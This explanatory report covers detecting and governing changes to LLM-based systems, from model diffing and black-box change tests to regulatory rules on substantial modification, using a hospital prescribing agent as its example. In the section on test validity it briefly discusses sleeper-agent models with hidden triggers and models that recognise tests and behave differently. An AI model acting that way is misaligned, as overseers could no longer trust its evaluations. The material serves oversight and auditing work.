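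As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A crosscoder is a program that learns to rebuild the activations of both the old and new models from one dictionary of features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, it may mark something that the update added. A researcher reads the passages that activate the feature, then strengthens or weakens it inside the model and checks whether the output changes.

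Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, because those help to rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In an artificial test with known differences, this recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones. They then compared Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, which has a different architecture. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views, which controlled whether the model censored its answers, and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. They also compared two other models and found a feature that made one of them refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

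The differences between two companies' models are probably larger than those the hospital would worry about after a minor update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow changes, which earlier crosscoders struggled to find. The paper tests its method on ten models of one to nine billion weights that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts. The method reliably found the internal patterns responsible. It outperformed other methods based on learned dictionaries of features, but only matched those that don't use one.

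Model diffing identifies possible differences between two versions of a model, but it can't show how much it may have missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on activations from the middle layers only, so differences in other layers might not appear. The method also requires the weights of both versions, so the hospital would have to ask the provider to run it. If the provider reported a new feature linked to, say, rounding numbers, the hospital could write test cases for rounding.

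### "The tests pass, so behaviour is unchanged"

This argument is common in change records and sounds stronger than it is. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The tests ran on the same version, with the same settings, that patients will encounter.
2. The test cases represent the requests that the agent will receive.
3. The scoring would register any change that matters.
4. There were enough trials to rule out a change as large as the margin.
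5. The model acts in tests as it does in use.

If all five are true, the hospital can be reasonably confident that behaviour has stayed within the margin for that range of requests, but it can't conclude that nothing has changed.

The hospital can check several premises directly. It can compare hashes and logged model names to help confirm that it tested the right configuration, as far as the provider reports it correctly. Before the test, it can calculate whether there are enough trials. To check the scoring, it can plant known errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in every fiftieth draft, and count how many the judge catches.

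It is harder to establish that the cases are representative. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. Such a model would pass any number of tests that lacked the trigger. An accidental fault can work the same way. If the new version mishandles a drug that the hospital does not yet stock, no stored case will expose the fault. A shadow run helps because it uses current requests, but it can cover only those that arrive while it is running.

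Testing an update assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. This is usually a safe assumption for ordinary software, which can't recognise a test unless a programmer gives it a way to. A language model, however, may notice clues that a request is artificial and respond differently. Anthropic used model diffing to track how signs of this awareness emerged while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken. An update can also change how readily a model recognises tests, so its scores could stay the same or improve while its behaviour in use gets worse.

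The hospital's stored cases may contain many such clues, like patients who are all called "Test", dates that are two years old, and missing nursing notes. Staff should make these details realistic and run the cases through the same tools as live requests. They can then compare the error rate on stored cases with the rate on similar patients in a shadow run. If the agent does much better on the stored cases, either those cases are easier than real ones or the model is treating them differently. The hospital should not rely on them until it knows which.

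The shadow run also has to look like real use to the model. When the shadow version places a draft in the queue, the substitute tool should return exactly the reply that the real queue would. An error message, or a reply containing the word "simulated", would let the model tell the two apart.

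## Detecting a provider's changes from outside

When a provider changes a model without notice, a hospital that uses it doesn't know when to test, and can detect the change only by sending requests and studying the replies. The same is true of researchers who compare providers, and of regulators with no power to inspect servers.

OpenAI returns a code called system_fingerprint with each reply, which should identify the configuration behind the endpoint. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 of these codes, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, including those pinned to a dated version, had a code stable enough to identify one configuration. The hospital can't use such an unstable code to tell which changes matter, so it has to test the replies themselves.

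### Comparing two samples

The approved model's answers vary from run to run, so one unfamiliar answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The hospital needs to compare a sample of answers from the day of approval with a sample from today. If *P* is the distribution of answers at approval and *Q* is the distribution now, the hospital is testing whether *P* = *Q*.

A tester can use a permutation test to check whether two samples of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The tester measures how far apart the two samples are, then pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the gap again. After 1,000 random splits, the tester counts how many gave a gap at least as large as the original. If only four did, chance alone would produce such a gap about 0.4 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence of a change.

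A hospital that doesn't have its provider's weights can compare today's answers only with answers it recorded earlier. It can find out whether the endpoint has changed since approval, but not whether the provider was serving the right model at the time of approval. With an open-weight model, a tester can also run the published files and compare the endpoint's answers with theirs.

These tests check for any difference, whereas an equivalence test allows differences within a margin. If the hospital finds a difference, it should rerun its stored cases to learn whether the system's behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

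### Whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare complete answers. They line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character. Let *W*₁ be the average count for two answers from the first sample, *W*₂ the average for two from the second, and *B* the average for one of each. The distance between the samples is

*D* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*

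Suppose two answers from the day of approval match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from today, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, an old and a new answer would also match at about 12 positions, and *D* would be close to zero.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue each of 25 Wikipedia fragments ten times, writing up to 50 tokens each time. They compared the original models' outputs with those of versions that had compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording). The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, but it was much less likely to detect weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits.

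They then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those of the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from the published one about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

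A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI disclosed that it compressed weights, yet all its endpoints passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) A failure doesn't show that answers got worse. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could score answers automatically, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

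### One token and its probabilities

Detecting a change from whole answers takes many tokens, because each token shows only which option the model picked and not how close the others came. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these numbers. Retraining or compressing a model typically alters nearly all its weights, so even this meaningless prompt gives slightly different probabilities afterwards.

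The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because of rounding and batching on the server, so the test compares averages. Let *aᵢ* be the average log probability of token *i* in the first sample, *bᵢ* its average in the second, and *n* the number of different tokens seen. The distance is

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*

If three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 at approval and average −0.53, −1.52 and −2.94 now, *S* is (0.03 + 0.08 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.05. The tester uses a permutation test to check whether 0.05 exceeds the usual fluctuation. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

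The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by retraining them slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. Log-probability tracking distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the older test could do so only when half the weights were deleted. Both methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

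At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sending each prompt once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the older test. At that pace, a test that compares ten replies with ten others needs ten hours to collect the new replies.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many endpoints don't return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and is about as sensitive as methods that use probabilities. It sends border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie for most likely.

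Suppose only two tokens matter and the first one's score is higher by *g*. At temperature *T*, the model picks the first token with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*))

The table shows how *p* moves when an update raises *g* by just 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update (*g* = 0) | First token ahead by 1 before the update (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
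| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

When a model's two most likely next tokens are tied, its choice between them is a coin toss. At a low temperature, even an otherwise imperceptible change to the model that breaks the tie makes it choose one of them almost always. The model gives the same token before and after the change if there was no tie to begin with.

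The general rule compares the signal, which is how far *p* moves, with the noise from random sampling. If an update changes the gap by a small amount *d*, then *p* moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*/*T*. The variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*² / *T*²

At a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at ¼, so the ratio is *d*²/(4*T*²) and grows without limit as *T* falls. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly like *e*^(−*g*/*T*), much faster than *T*², so the ratio goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens, provided the update doesn't move all the tied scores by the same amount.

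Exact ties between scores should almost never occur among real numbers, but computers round scores to a few digits, which makes ties more common. Variations between batches also tip near-ties one way or the other. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

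### How many prompts to combine

Suppose the hospital has a border input on which the approved model answers "A" or "B" equally often. Each day the hospital sends this input three times and raises an alarm if all three answers are the same. An unchanged model gives three identical answers with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, so the hospital would get a false alarm every four days on average.

Adding prompts makes false alarms more likely if any one prompt can raise the alarm. With five, the chance is 1 − (¾)⁵, or 76 per cent. If the hospital instead requires all five to give a single token, the chance falls to (¼)⁵, about 0.1 per cent, but an update that breaks four of the ties and leaves the fifth intact would be missed on three days out of four. Requiring at least four of the five catches that update at once and gives a false alarm on 1.6 per cent of days, or about once every two months.

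Chauvin and colleagues also use five prompts with three answers each, but they average a distance over the prompts instead of counting prompts. For each prompt, they compare each token's share of the three answers with its share of 50 answers collected at the start. If two tokens were equally likely at the start, this distance averages 0.25 when nothing has changed and is 0.5 when the model now always gives one of them. On altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Gao and colleagues' test, run at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

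### How often commercial endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Customers who relied on the model's name and didn't read the changelog would have been using another model without being told. The four-day rule filters out false alarms, but it would also have filtered out the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, which lasted less than two days.

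*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* covers a longer period, with hourly queries to 189 endpoints over more than four months in 2025. The researchers counted a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

| Provider | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Years of observation, all endpoints together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
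| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The rule is strict, so the true number of changes is probably higher. Most rows cover too little time to rank the providers, and DeepSeek's row is nearly meaningless. OpenAI's zero is more informative, because at the overall rate its endpoints would have had about six changes. Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's codes in a separate project, but the two results together suggest that many of the configuration changes behind those codes barely affect the output.

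All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Each host decides how to compress and run these models, so their behavior can change even though anyone can download the original files. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared hosts of one open-weight model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. They sent 800 short requests every few hours and accumulated the evidence over time so that repeated testing would not pile up false alarms. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, never changed, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm almost every time. Leshin and colleagues warn that a host that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware may always be unstable, in which case no single event explains the alarms.

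### Providers that try to evade the test

A provider could easily recognise an hourly request for one token after the letter "x" and send it to the original model, while sending other users' requests to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once.

For every prompt, the tester also collects 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. The copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely at each point in an answer. The tester scores each answer, including the endpoint's, by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, so answers with less likely wording score higher. The tester then calculates what fraction of the 100 answers score lower than the endpoint's. If the endpoint serves the same model, the fractions from 100 prompts spread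 evenly between 0 and 1, but if it serves a different model, they tend to bunch together, often near 1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that diverted between 0 and 100 per cent of their traffic to a version of Google's Gemma model compressed to 4 bits. Averaged over these shares, the rank test detected the substitution 39 per cent of the time and Gao and colleagues' test 21 per cent. With 8-bit compression, both detected it about 5 per cent of the time, the same as their false-alarm rate. The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial formatting. One host dropped the space at the start of each answer, which triggered Gao and colleagues' test every time.

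This method needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models and the hospital can't use it on its current provider. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knows how it works. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a harder case, in which the provider tunes an update until it answers the expected test prompts as the old version did. Sending more prompts of the expected kind would not expose this, however many were sent. The best defence is to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

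### Choices of tools

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools that models choose, an approach that suits agents whose providers return a tool call without any text. The method gives a model 20 tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, such as calendar programs from different companies. It runs each task 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records the share of runs in which the model picks each one. The distance between two endpoints is the sum of the squared differences between these shares, and a permutation test sets the threshold for treating the endpoints as different. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

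Wang and colleagues then tried three hidden system prompts on each of five models without changing the models' weights. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases, Gao and colleagues' test in 10, and the rank test in 8. A system prompt of one blank space was sometimes enough to trigger the text-based tests.

These are false alarms only if the goal is to identify the model behind the endpoint. The hospital also wants to know about hidden prompts, because a new one is an unapproved change to a configuration item. It could test both the wording of answers and the choice of tools. If only the wording has shifted, the provider has more likely altered something around the model than replaced it. Where the tokenizer is public, the hospital can also count the tokens in its request and compare the total with the number the provider reports. Wang and colleagues found unexplained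 extra tokens at five of nine endpoints they examined this way.

A provider can evade AgentProv by mixing models. The test detected the change when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 60 per cent of requests, but not on 50 per cent. They also trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices on known tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on new ones, which is another reason to keep some prompts private.

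*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with even simpler choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. With 250 requests, which cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents on the four models priced, the method could tell apart nearly all pairs of 16 current models, including closely related models from the same company. But changes to settings could also trigger an alarm when the model had not changed.

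### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

The cheapest methods need access that providers can withdraw. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned token probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI blocked one-token requests to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

Border inputs also require the customer to see the first token the model generates. If the provider hides a reasoning model's working, the customer pays for those tokens but cannot see the first one. Chauvin and colleagues had to exclude two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service for this reason. Where a provider returns the reasoning, they can look for ties at its first token, but each query costs more.

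### Harmless alarms and rare faults

An outside test can't identify the cause of a change. When Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At Chutes, the tokens decoded differently while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Lambda said it could not share details about suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply when asked about them.

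Missing a real change is the more dangerous error. A prompt consisting of "x" would not have triggered the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so even a random sample of 1,000 real requests would have had only about a 26 per cent chance of including an affected one. Routing faults can be almost as hard to detect. When Anthropic was misdirecting 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an hourly query would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging a day's replies would have hidden the fault.

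A steady result on the letter "x" gives the hospital little information about doses for patients with kidney failure, so the hospital should also rerun its stored cases after every alarm and on a fixed schedule. The monitoring requests should go through the same account, region and endpoint as the pharmacists' drafts, since a provider may serve different configurations to different customers under one name.

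## When a change needs a new approval

Once the hospital knows of a change, it has to decide whether the original approval still covers the agent. Regulators face the same problem with any product that its maker keeps updating. Makers would put off repairs if every correction needed a fresh approval, but if none did, an approved product could turn, one update at a time, into something nobody had assessed. A change that the earlier approval no longer covers is a substantial modification, though regimes name it and test for it differently.

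Tests for whether a change needs a new approval can consider which part changed, how the change affects risk, or whether it affects the product's purpose, and many regimes combine them. A test based on the changed part is the easiest to apply, because an engineer can compare a list of files with a list of regulated components. It is also the easiest to get wrong, as CrowdStrike did when it checked a dangerous file lightly because the file contained no code. Judging risk or purpose takes more work and leaves more room for disagreement.

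### The European Union's AI Act

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness, human oversight and record-keeping. Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system is on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

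Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider set them out in advance.

The Act is less clear about how much a change must affect compliance to need a new approval. Recital 128, in the explanatory part of the Act, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance. If a hospital replaced its operating system and found no difference in any test, the change would fit the recital's description but arguably not the article's, and in EU law a recital can't override an article.

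CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows that many ordinary updates fall in between. It describes a retailer whose approved software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the software to judge employees for promotion and adds video analysis, it has very likely made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer applies the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest year of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Much depends on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe them broadly.

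CERRE, a think tank, suggests borrowing from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. The guide's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not allow for it, or if it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, so that the manufacturer has to add safeguards. The manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect, so a second assessment can cost much less than the first. CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, are among the members that gave the series support or input.

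The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start dates but did not change the definition of a substantial modification. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

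A system already on the market by the date the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. One update can therefore bring an older system under all of those rules at once, and a maker may hold back a useful improvement to avoid this. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

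There is little official guidance. In June 2026 CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May, but these cover whether a system is high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one technical standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

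The closest finished model may be the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines a substantial modification in nearly the same way. CERRE describes draft guidance under that law for deciding whether a software update is a substantial modification. Manufacturers consider whether the update opens a new route for attackers or changes how likely or harmful a known risk is. The European Commission has since announced its guidance in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance covers only security, so it would not help the hospital judge a change in doses.

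### Medical devices in the United States

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Federal regulations (21 CFR 807.81) require a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. Because the rule covers changes that "could" have such an effect, a manufacturer may have to submit a new 510(k) even if it has not seen any harm.

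The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns this into a series of questions. A change needs no new submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity, with no other effect, or only returns the device to the specification the FDA cleared. For anything else, the manufacturer considers whether the change

- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards don't control
- requires a new or different safeguard against such harm
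- could significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use.

If every answer is no, and nothing else about the change suggests that a new submission is needed, the manufacturer writes down its reasoning in a "letter to file" and releases the change without one.

The exemption for changes that return a system to its specification suits ordinary repairs, but it relies on engineers knowing what a repair does. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround for the compiler bug without knowing what effect that would have.

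### Aircraft

In aviation, a change counts as major unless the applicant can show it is minor. Under the US rule (14 CFR 21.93), a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else affecting airworthiness. The European rule is similar. For a major change, the manufacturer must give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the supporting data before approval. For a minor change, the manufacturer can approve the change itself by a method the FAA has accepted and send the data later.

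DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, covers how much of the old evidence remains valid after a change. Engineers carry out a change impact analysis, tracing the altered code to the requirements it implements, the components that share its data, memory or processing time, and the tests that covered all of these. They then repeat only the affected work, so a change shown to be isolated needs little retesting.

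Engineers can trace a change through conventional software because they build the links between requirements, code and tests as they write it. In a language model, those links can be followed only as far as the weights. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025, and its planned first edition covers only models that finish training before they enter service.

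### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates to road vehicles in countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers need a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that the authority has audited their system for managing updates.

Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the update affects any approved system, such as the brakes or steering, or anything else needed for safe operation. It must also check whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. If the update affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documents the approval is based on, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides whether the approval stands, needs extending or needs new tests.

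The regulation also gives approved software an identification number, the RXSWIN, which the manufacturer must update when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up the approval it belongs to. Language models have no comparable identifier. OpenAI's system_fingerprint is unstable and does not refer to any approval.

### Security certificates

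The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. A certificate covers only the exact version that a laboratory evaluated. Under a procedure called assurance continuity, a developer who changes the product writes an impact analysis report listing each change and its effect on the evidence. If the effect is minor, the certification body extends its recognition to the new version without more laboratory work. If it is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any results that still hold.

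Whether a change is major depends on the evidence, so even a change that improves security can be major if the old tests no longer support the claims. The same reasoning suits a high-assurance AI system.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Cloud companies used to request approval for each one. Rules that FedRAMP issued in 2025 let participating companies give notice instead, in most cases:

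- For routine, recurring work, such as ordinary patching, no notice is needed.
- For an "adaptive" change, which needs some adjustment but doesn't alter the service's basic risks, notice is due within ten business days after the work is finished.
- For a "transformative" change, which alters those risks, the company gives notice of its initial plans 30 business days ahead and of its final plans 10 business days ahead, then reports again afterwards. Where feasible, customers can opt out.

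A change that raises the service's security category still needs a new assessment.

### Three updates to the hospital agent

The hospital is considering three updates. The provider offers a new model version. A manager wants the agent to submit routine orders without a pharmacist. An engineer proposes keeping logs for three months instead of two years, to save disk space.

The aviation, vehicle and security regimes would not cover a hospital agent, so the table applies their tests by analogy. Under medical device law, the EU exempts some devices that a hospital makes for its own use, and the US exempts some software whose advice a clinician can check independently. The table assumes that neither exemption applies.

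| Regime | Based on | New model version | Permission to submit orders | Logs kept for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compliance (largely risk) and intended purpose | New assessment if unplanned and it affects accuracy or another requirement | New assessment | Probably no new assessment, but breaks a separate duty |
| US medical devices | Risk and intended use | New submission likely | New submission | Letter to file |
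| Aircraft | Risk | Major | Major | Minor, unless airworthiness depends on the log |
| UN Regulation 156 | Altered part and its functions | Notify the authority | Notify the authority | No notice, unless the approval documents cover the log |
| Common Criteria | Altered part, then effect on evidence | Re-evaluation likely | Re-evaluation likely | Re-evaluation likely if the certificate covers log storage |
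| FedRAMP | Risk to security and privacy | Notice afterwards | Notice beforehand likely | Breaks a required control |

The regimes agree most about giving the agent permission to submit orders. An engineer could do this by editing one line of the policy, without changing the model or the agent's code. But the agent's purpose would change from drafting orders to placing them, and it would lose the pharmacist's check that its safety case depends on. A test that looked only for code changes would not require a new approval.

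The rules disagree about the new model. If the hospital's tests show that every kind of error has stayed within its margin, the hospital could argue under the AI Act that the change hasn't affected compliance. Under the US device rule, it would still have to show that the change *could not* significantly affect safety, which is hard when nobody can trace what the new weights do. Aviation's rule puts the burden of proof on the applicant from the start. In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an approved AI service counts as an adaptive change, provided it doesn't expose federal data to new services. This is reasonable for a programme concerned with data security, but it means doses could change two weeks before the customer heard about it.

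Because of a gap in the AI Act, cutting log retention to three months would break the law without triggering a new assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to the requirements in Section 2 of its chapter on high-risk systems, which include the ability to record events, but the duty to keep those records for at least six months is in Section 3. The change mostly doesn't matter under the safety regimes, because no draft would be any different. It does matter under the security regimes, because they count the log as one of the product's protections. The hospital should take the change seriously too, because it may have to investigate a wrong dose a year later.

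None of the tests deals well with products that depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's surgical risk, and its score influences the anaesthetic advice from System B and the alarm thresholds in System C. System D then uses System C's estimate of deterioration to manage beds. The vendor of System A retrains it on newer patients, under a plan agreed in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so System C may raise alarms too late even though nobody has changed it. Regulation 156 requires a car manufacturer to look for such effects, and the manufacturer can do so because it is responsible for the whole car. In the hospital, nobody is responsible for looking for them unless the hospital assigns someone.

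### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

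In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit on stabilizer movement to about 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS now relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the trim, so the movements could add up.

Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the increase, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

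The MAX was already going through certification as a major change to the 737, so nobody needed to decide whether MCAS required approval, and the test for major and minor changes was not the weak point. Boeing gave MCAS more authority during the approval, while key FAA staff were still relying on a description of the weaker version. The extra authority also made a gap in the safety work far more dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unintended stabiliser movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one, along with the several other alerts that failure would set off.

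The hospital could repeat this mistake. Its safety assessment describes an agent that only drafts prescriptions. If managers let the agent submit repeat prescriptions, then routine antibiotics, then everything outside intensive care, each step might look small beside the one before. The assessment should state the limits it depends on, including the agent's permissions, the highest dose it may draft and the pharmacist's check. The release software could compare each policy with those limits and block any update that exceeds them until someone has redone the assessment.

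### When makers classify their own changes

In most of these regimes, the company that wants to release a change also decides how serious it is. For most of the uses in Annex III, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the whole conformity assessment without an outside body. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) explains that the provider also makes the initial decision on whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. An FDA inspector may never read a particular letter to file. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees.

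The practical case for this arrangement is that manufacturers make far more changes than a regulator could examine, and they know their products better. But a company that classifies a change as minor saves months of work, and it usually makes that decision when a release is already late. Regulators have three main ways to counter this incentive.

**Audits of the process.** Under Regulation 156, the authority examines how a manufacturer assesses updates instead of examining every update. This can reveal that a company has no proper procedure or that its engineers ignore the one it has. It is much less likely to reveal a single bad judgement by a company with good paperwork, and up to three years can pass before the certificate needs renewing.

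**Notification.** Under FedRAMP's rules, customers learn of many changes that no official has to approve. Sending a notice takes little effort, and it allows a customer to test the change against its own margins. But the company decides whether to send one based on how it has labelled the change, so customers don't hear about a change wrongly labelled as routine. After the MAX crashes, the US Congress passed a stricter requirement. A 2020 law makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots.

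An inspector can also review a random sample of the changes that a company classified as minor. If the company misjudged ten of 200 such changes in a year, an inspector who checks 20 has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it misjudged only one, the chance falls to one in ten, and a single misjudged change can be serious. A misjudged change to the MCAS flight-control software contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Inspectors should therefore review every change to permissions, safeguards and logging, and sample the rest.

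Under the Common Criteria, the certification body reviews the developer's impact report before the certificate covers the new version. This is the strongest of these checks. It is practical for a smart card with two releases a year, but a model provider that adjusts its servers every day could not wait for a review of each change.

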